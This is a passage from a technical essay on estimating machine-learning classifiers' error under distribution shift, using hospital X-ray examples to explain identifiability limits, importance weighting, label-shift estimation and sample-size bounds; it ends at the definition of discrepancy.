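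Uniform convergence isn't a secure alternative. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) reviews results on both sides and finds it still unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks. Basic bounds based on the information that the weights contain about the sample grow with the number of parameters, as Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues point out, and become useless for deep networks. Newer versions avoid this by using a larger set of examples, where the network is trained on a random part and its losses on the two parts are compared. This requires labelled examples that the network didn't train on, which could also be used to test it directly.

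A hospital with 5,000 X-rays can at least gather evidence of loss stability. It can train the network on 3,000, 3,600 and 4,262 of them and test each version on the same remaining 738. If the error rate has levelled off, adding the last 738 X-rays to the training set probably won't change it much either, although no theorem guarantees this for an ordinary network.

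## What do unlabelled inputs reveal about error on a new distribution?

A hospital that has a developer's labelled X-rays but no diagnoses for its own may be unable to tell how often a program would misdiagnose its patients, however many X-rays it has. If the link between images and diagnoses could differ from the developer's in any way, the hospital can't rule out any error rate from 0 to 1.

The developer's data and the hospital's unlabelled X-rays allow no better guarantee on an estimate of a yes-or-no program's error at the hospital than always answering 0.5. The same data and X-rays could come from a world where every patient at the hospital has the diagnosis the program gives, or from one where every patient has the opposite diagnosis. The program's error is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so any number the evaluator reports is off by at least 1/2 in at least one of them.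 Making the estimate random doesn't help, because it has the same distribution in both worlds and so misses by 1/2 or more at least half the time in at least one of them.

In the parity example, more data of the same kind would have resolved the uncertainty. Here, more unlabelled X-rays cannot show which world is real, but a single diagnosed patient from the target hospital would.

A change of convention alone can produce the second world, as Steinhardt and Liang (2016) point out in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. If a program learns to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and people then swap the digits' names, the images stay the same but every answer becomes wrong.

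The two worlds can arise even if the probability of each label given the image is the same at source and target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two features, restated here for X-rays. At the source hospital, every patient with a shadow on the lung had pneumonia and was X-rayed on a portable machine, while every other patient had no pneumonia and was X-rayed on a fixed one. At the target hospital, patients with a shadow are X-rayed on the fixed machine and the others on the portable one. A program that reports pneumonia when it finds a shadow makes no errors at the source. Its target error is 0 if the patients with a shadow are the ones with pneumonia, and 1 if the patients X-rayed on the portable machine are. The source data fit both rules, and a radiologist would reject the second only because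 of medical knowledge from outside the data.

### When the error of every program is identifiable

Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that a target patient with X-ray $x$ has pneumonia. The source distribution, the target's inputs and the evaluator's assumptions about the shift together leave some set of possible functions $\eta$. Proposition 1 of Garg and colleagues states that the error of every classifier is identifiable exactly when this set has one member. (Functions that differ only on inputs of probability zero count as the same.)

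If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the label of $x$ is "yes", a classifier $f$ errs on $x$ with probability $\eta(x)$ when it answers "no" and $1-\eta(x)$ when it answers "yes", so $\eta$ and the distribution of inputs determine its error.

For the other direction, suppose two different functions $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are both possible. Let $f$ answer "no" wherever $\eta$ is larger and "yes" wherever $\eta'$ is larger. On each such input, $f$ is more likely to be wrong under $\eta$ than under $\eta'$, and the difference in its total error is

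$$L_\eta(f) - L_{\eta'}(f) = \int |\eta(x) - \eta'(x)|\; p_T(x)\,dx > 0.$$

The evaluator has the same data in both cases, so the error of $f$ is not identifiable. If the two functions give 80 and 30 per cent for a tenth of the hospital's X-rays and agree on the rest, the error of $f$ differs by 5 percentage points between the two cases, and any estimate is off by at least 2.5 points in one of them.

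No method can therefore estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Any method that works relies on some assumption, stated or not, and so does the method Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper, which uses a network's confidence.

They also say the result shows that identifying the accuracy is as hard as identifying the best predictor. This is true for an evaluator who must be able to judge every program. Suppose one type of image makes up 10 per cent of the hospital's X-rays. One program reports pneumonia for this type and has an error of 14 per cent. A second program differs only in reporting no pneumonia for this type, and has an error of 20 per cent. The difference of 6 points must equal $10 \times (2\eta - 1)$, so $\eta$ is 0.8 for this type. Anyone who could look up the error of every program could work out $\eta$ everywhere this way, and so find the best predictor,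 which answers "yes" wherever $\eta$ is above one half.

Judging every program is harder than finding the best one, because you can know which program is best without knowing its error. If $\eta$ is 0.6 on every image, or 0.9 on every image, the best program always answers "yes", but its error is 40 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

### One set of observations, two errors

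Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two bell curves. To put numbers on their example, suppose an opacity score summarises each X-ray. In the source distribution, scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on $-1$ for healthy patients and on $+1$ for patients with pneumonia. If 80 per cent of patients are healthy, the best rule reports pneumonia for scores above $(\ln 4)/2$, or about 0.69. It misclassifies 4.5 per cent of healthy patients and 38 per cent of sick ones, so its source error is 11.2 per cent.

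At the target hospital, the distribution of scores is a mixture of the same two curves, but with only 20 per cent of the weight on the lower one. There are no diagnoses. Under label shift, this means that 80 per cent of patients have pneumonia, so the rule's error is $0.2 \times 0.045 + 0.8 \times 0.38$, or about 31.3 per cent. Under covariate shift, a patient with score $x$ has pneumonia with the same probability as at the source,

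$$\eta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 4e^{-2x}}.$$

The resulting chance of a mistake, averaged over the target's scores, is 18.9 per cent. A method that is right under one assumption is therefore off by more than 12 percentage points under the other. The disease rate would be 80 per cent under label shift and about 49 per cent under covariate shift, so the hospital could tell the two assumptions apart if it knew from its records how common pneumonia is.

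The errors under label shift and covariate shift can be equal, although Garg and colleagues say they differ for every classifier. Suppose half the source patients are healthy and the rule reports pneumonia for scores above 0. It then errs on 15.9 per cent of both healthy and sick patients, so its error under label shift is 15.9 per cent whatever the mix. Its error under covariate shift is also 15.9 per cent, because scores of $x$ and $-x$ carry the same risk of a mistake, and changing the weights of the two curves only moves patients between $x$ and $-x$.

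In this case the evaluator knows the rule's error but not the best rule. If the target again has 80 per cent of its weight on the upper curve, the best threshold is 0 under covariate shift and $-0.69$ under label shift.

### What one program's error requires

The error of a fixed program is one number, and sometimes one extra fact is enough to determine it. If a program never reports pneumonia, its error equals the disease rate, so we can know the error without knowing which images show the disease.

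More useful programs need stronger assumptions. Suppose three programs make their mistakes independently of one another, and each errs equally often on healthy and sick patients. On a hospital's unlabelled X-rays, programs 1 and 2 agree 74 per cent of the time, programs 1 and 3 agree 66 per cent of the time, and programs 2 and 3 agree 62 per cent of the time. Let $b_i$ be the accuracy of program $i$ minus its error. For each pair, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is $b_i b_j$, which gives

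$$b_1 b_2 = 0.48, \qquad b_1 b_3 = 0.32, \qquad b_2 b_3 = 0.24.$$

Hence $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so program 1 is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. An evaluator who assumes that it beats chance can conclude that its error is 10 per cent. The best predictor remains unknown, because the images may contain information that none of the three programs uses.

Steinhardt and Liang extend this idea, which they trace to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, to several classes, unequal error rates and other kinds of loss. The number of unlabelled examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the number of classes, but not with the number of input features, and the target need not resemble the source. The weak point is the assumption that the programs' errors are independent. Programs trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult images, so they agree more often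 than their accuracy warrants and the method overestimates their accuracy.

*Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, 2010) also estimates error rates from unlabelled data alone. Its sequel, *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010), assumes that the class frequencies are known, as disease rates often are, and that a classifier's scores follow a bell curve within each class.

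Unlabelled X-rays may not reveal even which of two programs is better. They do reveal the share of X-rays on which the programs disagree, and the programs' error rates can differ by no more than that share. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) consider a "student" model that learns only from the predictions of a weaker "supervisor". They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data. The student's mean squared error is higher than the supervisor's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Without labels, any procedure for deciding whether the student improves on its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

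Li and Cai also find that if the evaluator knows that the student's class of functions contains the true function, unlabelled data determine how much each student improves on its supervisor, but may not determine which mixture of supervisors would train the best student.

### Can the inputs show what kind of shift occurred?

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. In the first section's example, a shadow on the lung appeared in 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and in a smaller share of those without it. If 95 per cent of a new hospital's X-rays show a shadow, no mix of the two groups can produce that rate. Covariate shift is harder to refute, because it allows any new distribution of inputs.

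A change in unlabelled inputs usually has several possible explanations. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. If recorded activity falls, users may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Alternatively, the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case cancellations won't change.

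Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. Importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the matching had failed. Optimal transport, which assumes that only the recorded features have changed, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the matching had failed. When both causes were present, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that the score hadn't changed was off by only 0.06. They propose monitoring the software that produces the features, so that a failed match leaves a trace. That trace is evidence about the cause of the shift that the features alone don't contain.

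### When source and target partly overlap

Suppose the evaluator is willing to assume that label probabilities stay the same for every kind of image that occurs at both hospitals. Let $O$ be the set of such images, and let $m$ be the share of the target's X-rays outside it. The target error is then

$$L_T(h) = \int_O p_T(x)\,\Pr_S[\,h(x) \neq y \mid x\,]\,dx \;+\; m\,e,$$

where $e$ is the program's error rate on images outside $O$. The source labels and the target's inputs determine the first term, but $e$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The error therefore lies in an interval of width $m$. Without further assumptions the interval can't be narrowed, because the two-world argument applies in full to the images outside $O$.

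For example, 8 per cent of a hospital's X-rays might come from a type of machine that the source never used. If the program errs on 12.5 per cent of the rest, those errors contribute 11.5 points to the total error, which is therefore between 11.5 and 19.5 per cent. More unlabelled X-rays won't narrow this range, but labels from the new machine will. With 119 of them, the evaluator can estimate the error on that machine's images to within 12.5 points with 95 per cent confidence, and so the total error to within 1 point. Getting the same guarantee by counting mistakes on a random sample of all the hospital's X-rays would take 18,445 labels. This reduction depends on the label probabilities for the other 92 per cent being the same as in the source, and on having enough source data to estimate the error there precisely.

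Statisticians have long used intervals of this kind for missing data. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) cites a 1989 result by Manski that when some values of a quantity between 0 and 1 are missing, the interval for its average is as wide as the share of values missing. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, derive similar intervals for the effect of a medical treatment when some kinds of patient always or never receive it. They also allow the evaluator to treat thinly covered cases as not covered at all. This widens the interval but removes the noisiest part of the estimate, so the combined uncertainty can be smaller.

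Assumptions about the uncovered cases narrow the interval further. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) assume that the average outcome changes only gradually from one case to similar ones. Suppose the program reports no pneumonia for all images from the new machine, and the most similar images in $O$ show pneumonia 20 per cent of the time. If the rate can differ by at most 10 points between images this similar, the program errs on 10 to 30 per cent of the new machine's images, and its total error is between 12.3 and 13.9 per cent. The data can't confirm the 10-point limit, so Khan and colleagues suggest varying it to see how much the conclusion changes.

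X-rays from two real hospitals may hardly overlap. A network could almost always tell Mount Sinai's images from NIH's, so $m$ may be close to 1 for that pair and the interval nearly useless. An evaluator could get complete overlap by describing the images more coarsely, for example by whether they show a shadow. But Johansson and colleagues show that label probabilities that stay the same across distributions for full images can change for such summaries. If the new hospital has more patients with heart failure, which also causes shadows, a shadow will indicate pneumonia less often there.

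The evaluator can instead assume that label probabilities change only by a limited amount. If none changes by more than 5 percentage points, the program's error is within 5 points of the covariate shift estimate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses such limits to bound a model's performance when past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded.

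*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) uses a model with one unknown number. For yes-or-no labels, its simplest form multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every image. A factor of 1 is covariate shift. Label shift also fits the model, because a change in the disease rate multiplies all the odds equally. In the first section's shadow example, covariate shift has a factor of 1, which implies a disease rate of 35 per cent and an error of 17 per cent. Label shift has a factor of 1/9, which implies a disease rate of 10 per cent and an error of 28 per cent. If the hospital knows its rate is 20 per cent, the factor must be about 0.31 and the error about 21 per cent.

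### Reliable answers for every diagnosis

Some programs return a set of plausible diagnoses instead of one. A hospital might require that, for each disease, the set include that disease for at least 90 per cent of the patients who have it. This requirement, called *classwise coverage*, is stricter than 90 per cent coverage overall, which a program can reach even if it leaves a rare disease out of the sets for nearly everyone who has it. A program can achieve classwise coverage without any labels by always listing every disease, but such sets are useless, so the sets must also be small.

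Han, Qu and colleagues proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026) that labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs are not enough for this when the shift is unrestricted. Their proof uses two worlds that differ only in who has a certain disease. For example, 5 per cent of patients might have the disease and show its usual signs, while another 20 per cent look quite different. None of that 20 per cent has the disease in the first world, but all of them do in the second.

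In the second world, 80 per cent of the patients with the disease are atypical. Even if the program lists the disease for all the typical patients, it must also list it for at least 87.5 per cent of the atypical ones, because $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.9$. The program can't distinguish the two worlds, so it does the same in the first, where these listings add at least 17.5 unnecessary diagnoses per 100 patients.

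Labels from the target remove the problem. Han and colleagues score each possible disease for a patient, with lower scores for better fits, and list every disease whose score is below a threshold for that disease. They set the threshold from the scores of target patients diagnosed with the disease. With $n$ such patients, there is a probability of $0.9^n$ that all their scores fall below the level needed for 90 per cent coverage, in which case even the highest score would be too low a threshold. To guarantee coverage for all 60 diseases at once with 95 per cent confidence, the method requires this probability to be at most $0.05/120$ for each disease, which takes 74 labels per disease, or 4,440 in total. If a disease has fewer labels, the method lists it for every patient.

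Those 74 labels make a finite threshold possible but not an accurate one. To get all $K$ thresholds within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values, the number of labels per class must grow as

$$\frac{\log K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Han and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible when every class gets the same number of labels, fixed in advance. In their experiment with 60 types of human action, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on target labels, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Rare classes require more labelling if the hospital can't select patients by disease. It would have to diagnose about 7,400 patients to find 74 with a disease that affects 1 per cent of them.

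The theorem allows for the worst possible shift, and source labels sometimes do better in practice. Under label shift, for instance, the scores within each class don't change, so thresholds from the source remain valid. Han and colleagues set a single threshold on clip art of everyday objects and applied it to photographs. Coverage was 98.1 per cent overall but only 19.2 per cent in the worst class. Separate source thresholds for each class raised worst-class coverage to 86.4 per cent. Separate thresholds helped less in a move from sketches to photographs with 345 classes, where they raised worst-class coverage from 45.6 to 61.7 per cent and the average prediction set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9. Worst-class coverage stayed near zero with either method in a move between two motion-capture datasets recorded with different sensors.

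## How many samples are needed when only inputs or class frequencies change?

The target error is identifiable under covariate shift or label shift, so a hospital that assumes either one can estimate a program's error on its own patients from the developer's labelled X-rays and its own unlabelled ones. The number of X-rays it needs depends on how much its patients differ from the developer's, and on whether it already knows which kinds of patient are more common in its own data and by how much.

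### Reweighting the source

Covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs. The importance weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ measures that change. If every target input is possible in the source, then

$$L_T(h) = \sum_x p_T(x)\Pr[h(x)\neq y \mid x] = \sum_x p_S(x)\,w(x)\Pr[h(x)\neq y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_S[\,w(x)\,\ell\,],$$

where $\ell$ is the zero–one loss of $h$. So the evaluator can take $n$ labelled source examples that the program did not train on and average the weighted mistakes:

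$$\hat L_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell_i.$$

This estimate is right on average for every $n$, and the same labels can serve another hospital with different weights. But large weights make it noisy. Since $\ell$ is at most 1,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat L_T) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2\ell^2] - L_T^2}{n} \;\leq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}{n} = \frac{1+\chi^2}{n}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* of the target from the source, defined as $\mathbb{E}_S[(w-1)^2]$. The last equality holds because the weights average 1 over the source.

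Suppose 90 per cent of the source's X-rays come from the radiology department (group A) and 10 per cent from the bedside (group B). At the target hospital the shares are 10 and 90 per cent. A program errs on 2 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so its source error is 3.8 per cent and its target error is 18.2 per cent. The weights are 1/9 for A and 9 for B, and their second moment is

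$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{81} + 0.1 \times 81 \approx 8.1.$$

Without a shift it would be 1, so the shift makes the bound require about eight times as many labels. For this program, the weighted estimate needs nearly 11 times as many labels as counting mistakes on target X-rays. By the normal approximation, a margin of 5 points takes about 2,440 source labels instead of 229 target labels. The weighted estimate needs more labels because the program makes most of its mistakes in group B, where the weights are large. In 1,000 source X-rays, about 100 belong to group B, and the program gets about 20 of those wrong. Each of these mistakes adds 0.9 points to the estimate.

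A guarantee that doesn't use the program's error rates takes more labels. Hoeffding's inequality for losses between 0 and 9 multiplies the earlier 738 by 81, which gives about 60,000. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a bound that depends mainly on the second moment and only weakly on the largest weight $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_T \leq \hat L_T + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2(1+\chi^2)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

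Using it in both directions reduces the number to about 25,000. The divergence also appears in a lower bound on the error. If the class contains a hypothesis that is always wrong, Cortes and colleagues show that some estimate is off by at least $\sqrt{\chi^2/4n}$ with a fixed, though very small, probability. Practitioners often summarise the loss of precision as an *effective sample size*, $n/(1+\chi^2)$. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains how this relates to the divergence. Here 1,000 source labels have an effective sample size of 123.

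### A certificate that needs no target data

If no weight exceeds some number $B$, then

$$L_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S[\,w\,\ell\,] \leq B\,L_S(h).$$

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives this inequality in terms of the inverse ratio. The evaluator needs to know only that no input has become more than $B$ times as common, not which inputs have become more common. In the example, the upper bound is $9 \times 3.8$, or 34.2 per cent, nearly twice the true error of 18.2 per cent.

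The certificate is much more useful when the source error can be made very small. In the first section, 59 examples were enough to learn a threshold rule with source error below 5 per cent, if a perfect threshold exists. With 538 examples, the source error is below $5/9$ of a per cent with the same confidence, so the target error is below 5 per cent on every target with $B \leq 9$. An evaluator who has seen no target X-rays can then answer 2.5 per cent and be within 2.5 points of the truth, so in this case learning well on the source is enough to make the target error estimable.

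Ben-David points out that the certificate may become meaningless when no rule has a source error near zero. If the best rule errs on 12 per cent of source patients and the ratio is 9, the bound is 108 per cent.

The ratio may also matter only for some inputs. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) uses the largest excess target error among hypotheses in the class with small excess source error, where excess error is the amount by which a hypothesis's error exceeds that of the best in the class. Suppose source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 0.6. Any threshold rule with a source error of at most 1 per cent has its threshold between 0.59 and 0.61. If target scores in that band are at most twice as common as in the source, the rule's target error is at most 2 per cent, even if other scores are 50 times as common.

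### How fast the required sample grows

The weights are modest with two groups, but they multiply across independent features. Suppose each patient's record has $N$ independent yes-or-no findings, each present in 20 per cent of source patients and 40 per cent of target patients. A finding that is present doubles the weight, and one that is absent multiplies it by 0.75. The second moment of the weight for one finding is $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 0.5625 = 1.25$. For $N$ findings it is $1.25^N$, which is 9.3 for ten findings and 4.9 billion for a hundred.

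The variance overstates the difficulty, because it can depend on enormous weights that hardly ever occur even in the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the required sample is roughly $e^{D}$, where

$$D = \mathbb{E}_T[\,\ln w(x)\,]$$

is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the target from the source. For the findings, $D$ is about $0.105N$, so $e^D$ is about 2.8 for ten findings, 187 for fifty and 35,000 for a hundred. This is far below the variance figure but still exponential in $N$.

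To see why fewer examples fail, suppose the source sample has only $n = e^{D-t}$ examples. Weights average 1 over the source, so a source example has a weight above $a$ with probability at most $1/a$. The chance that any of the $n$ examples has a weight above $e^{D-t/2}$ is therefore at most $e^{-t/2}$. When $\ln w$ stays close to its average $D$ in the target, nearly all target patients have weights above that level, so the source sample is unlikely to include anyone with a weight typical of the target. For a program that is always wrong, the estimated error is the average weight in the sample, which comes out near 0 although the true error is 1.

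Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes that case, but not others. If a program errs on exactly the inputs with weights below $e^{D-t/2}$, its target error is close to 0, but the normalised estimate is exactly 1 with probability at least $1-e^{-t/2}$.

The threshold $e^D$ is only a rough estimate of the sample size needed. For a hundred findings, the typical variation of $\ln w$ is about 4.8, which corresponds to a factor of more than 100 in the sample size. The upper bound also has a loose constant. For a sample of $e^{D+t}$ examples, the bound includes the term $e^{-t/4}$, and reducing that term to 0.05 takes about 160,000 times $e^D$ examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

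They also warn against judging the estimate's precision by the variance of the weighted losses in the sample, because that variance is small when the sample contains no patients with large weights. For rare failures, where the evaluator wants a small relative error, they replace $D$ with the divergence of the *failing* target cases from the source. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes a gap between their upper and lower bounds with a necessary and sufficient condition.

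Even with one feature, the second moment can be infinite. Cortes and colleagues show that if the source and target both follow bell curves, it is finite only when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. They also trained classifiers on reweighted points from two-dimensional bell curves. The classifiers quickly became accurate when the ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 their error stayed near 50 per cent even with 5,000 points, because a few extreme points carried almost all the weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error may still be moderate when the second moment is infinite.

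A hospital can sometimes avoid large weights by ignoring irrelevant findings. Garg and colleagues extend reweighting to a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label. If both the diagnosis and the program's answer depend on only ten of the hundred findings, the evaluator can compute the weights from those ten, which reduces their second moment from 4.9 billion to 9.3.

### When nobody knows the weights

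So far the evaluator has known the weights. With two groups, a few hundred unlabelled X-rays from each hospital are enough to estimate them, but estimating them for whole images is much harder because images practically never repeat. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under assumptions that seem to make the problem trivial.

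In terms of X-rays, their construction has a million possible images, half of which show pneumonia. Nobody knows in advance which half. The source hospital produces all the images equally often. The target hospital produces only the images with pneumonia, or only those without, again equally often. The following assumptions all hold:

- Each image has the same diagnosis at both hospitals, so this is covariate shift.
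- No image is more than twice as common in the target as in the source.
- The class has only two rules, "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia", and one of them is perfect on the target.

The evaluator has labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and must decide whether the target's images are the positive half or the negative half. Two samples of a few hundred images will usually have no image in common, whether they come from the same half or from opposite halves. So until some image appears in both samples, the data give practically no evidence about which half the target uses. With 387 images from each hospital, there is an 86 per cent chance that no image appears in both samples, and then no learner is right much more than half the time.

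In general, with $|X|$ possible images, no algorithm can get within error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ from fewer than

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

images in total, for $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is about 775 for a million images. For pictures of just 100 black or white dots, it is about $9 \times 10^{14}$.

Estimating the error is as hard as learning here, because the program that always reports pneumonia has a target error of either 0 or 1. Unlike in the two-world argument of the previous section, though, the error is identifiable, because enough unlabelled images would produce a match. The difficulty comes entirely from the unknown weights. An evaluator who knew them would need only one source image with weight 2, and there is a 31/32 probability that five source images include at least one. One diagnosed target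 patient would also be enough.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures this kind of uncertainty by the entropy of the target labels given both samples, and proves that this entropy gives a lower bound on any learner's error. In the construction, the entropy stays at nearly one bit per image, the maximum for a yes-or-no label, until a match appears.

Ben-David and Urner prove a similar lower bound for the case where images that look alike have the same diagnosis. Real X-rays are usually like this, and near matches should then help as well as exact ones. If 20 features, each between 0 and 1, describe every image, and images with different diagnoses are always at least a third apart, the bound for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is still about 800,000 images. They also give settings with nearly matching upper bounds, in which most of the images can be unlabelled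 ones from the target. One of their methods divides the input space into small boxes and learns only from source examples whose box also contains a target input. The number of labels it needs depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, while the number of unlabelled images grows exponentially with the number of features.

When the weights have no upper limit, estimating them is harder than adapting a predictor to the covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that estimating the weights requires a substantially larger unlabelled sample to guarantee the same rate of convergence.

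### When only the class frequencies change

Label shift is easier because there is only one weight per class, $w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, however many pixels an image has. The target's class frequencies are unknown, but a program's answers reveal them. Write $\hat y$ for the program's answer. Under label shift each class keeps its appearance, so the program gives each answer equally often within a class at both hospitals. Therefore

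$$p_T(\hat y) = \sum_y p_S(\hat y \mid y)\,p_T(y) = \sum_y p_S(\hat y, y)\,w(y).$$

The numbers $p_S(\hat y, y)$ form the program's *confusion matrix* $C$, which the evaluator can estimate from labelled source data. The frequencies of the program's answers on unlabelled target inputs form a list $\mu$. If $C$ has an inverse, the weights are $w = C^{-1}\mu$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) analyses this method, which epidemiologists had used since the 1960s.

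Suppose a program gives these results at the source hospital, where 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Program reports pneumonia | 16% | 8% |
| Program reports none | 4% | 72% |

At the target hospital it reports pneumonia for 45 per cent of patients. The weights must satisfy

$$0.16\,w_1 + 0.08\,w_0 = 0.45, \qquad 0.04\,w_1 + 0.72\,w_0 = 0.55,$$

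so $w_1 = 2.5$ and $w_0 = 0.625$. Half the target's patients have pneumonia, and the program's target error is $0.04 \times 2.5 + 0.08 \times 0.625 = 0.15$, compared with 12 per cent at the source. The second moment of the weights is only 1.6.

The method works badly when the program gives nearly the same answers for both classes. Let $s$ be the share of pneumonia cases that the program reports and $f$ its share of false alarms among other patients. If it reports pneumonia for a share $r$ of the target's patients, the disease rate is

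$$q = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, so if $r$ is off by 1 percentage point, $q$ is off by 1.4 points and the estimated error by 0.14. For a second program with $s = 0.35$ and $f = 0.30$, the same mistake in $r$ shifts $q$ by 20 points and the estimated error by 7. Even if the evaluator knows $s$ and $f$ exactly, estimating the error to within 1 point with 95 per cent confidence requires 377 unlabelled X-rays for the first program and about 904,000 for the second. If $s = f$, the matrix has no inverse and every disease rate fits the data.

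Lipton and colleagues prove that the squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\ln n}{n} + \frac{k\ln m}{m}\right),$$

with $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target inputs and $k$ classes. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, which is zero when the program cannot tell some classes apart. A rare class also makes $\sigma$ small. Even for a perfect program, $\sigma$ equals the frequency of the rarest class, which was 0.012 for pneumonia at NIH. The guarantee also requires $n > 80\ln(n)/\sigma^2$, and with that $\sigma$ it applies only from about 9 million source examples.

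If the program under test has a poor confusion matrix, the evaluator can estimate the weights with a different program. For example, a hospital can use an accurate program to estimate its disease rate, then calculate a worse program's error from that rate and the worse program's source confusion matrix. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes other remedies. The evaluator can use the program's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, pull the weights towards 1 to reduce noise, or choose the weights that make the target inputs most likely.

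### If the assumption is wrong

An evaluator who assumes the wrong kind of shift can get the wrong error rate and expect the wrong kind of mistake. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia program trained in August, when 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease. The program reports pneumonia in about 0.1 per cent of patients until January, when it starts reporting it in 5 per cent. Suppose that in August it caught half the cases and half its reports were false alarms. Under label shift, the January disease rate is about 10 per cent and the program's error is about 5 per cent, nearly all of it missed cases. Under covariate shift with the program's output as the input, patients with the same output are as likely to have pneumonia as they were in August. The disease rate and the error are then both about 2.5 per cent, and nearly all the mistakes are false alarms. So the hospital can't tell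 from the reports alone whether it should worry about untreated patients or unnecessary treatment.

The same problem affects learning. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but where reweighting greatly improves the learner in one and badly harms it in the other.

The evaluator can still test some parts of the assumptions without target labels. Under label shift, if the confusion matrix has an inverse, the frequencies of the program's answers stay the same exactly when the class frequencies do. The evaluator can therefore detect a change in the disease rate by comparing the program's answers rather than whole images. This test assumes label shift. To refute that assumption, the evaluator must find, as in the previous section, a feature or an answer whose frequency no mix of the two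 classes could produce. A yes-or-no answer can refute label shift only if its rate falls outside the range from $f$ to $s$, so scores with more levels make a better test.

Under covariate shift, the evaluator can test the weights. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) gives a test, valid at any sample size, that uses samples from two densities to check whether their ratio is proportional to a stated function. The test can detect wrong weights, but because it uses only inputs, it cannot show whether images relate to labels in the same way at both hospitals.

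A small number of target labels is enough to check that. In the example with groups A and B, the weighted estimate was 18.2 per cent. Suppose the hospital diagnoses 40 of its own patients, chosen at random, and rejects the estimate if the program is wrong on 12 or more. If 18.2 per cent is correct, the hospital will mistakenly reject it about 5 per cent of the time. If the true error is 40 per cent, it will reject the estimate about 93 per cent of the time.

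## Do distances between distributions bound the error on the new one?

Importance weights for whole images are hard to estimate, but comparing the rules in one class can take much less information. The error rates of two rules can differ only because of images on which the rules disagree, so an evaluator can check how often such images occur at each hospital.

The *discrepancy* between source and target is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in a class $H$, in how often two rules disagree:

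$$\mathrm{disc} = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|\Pr_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

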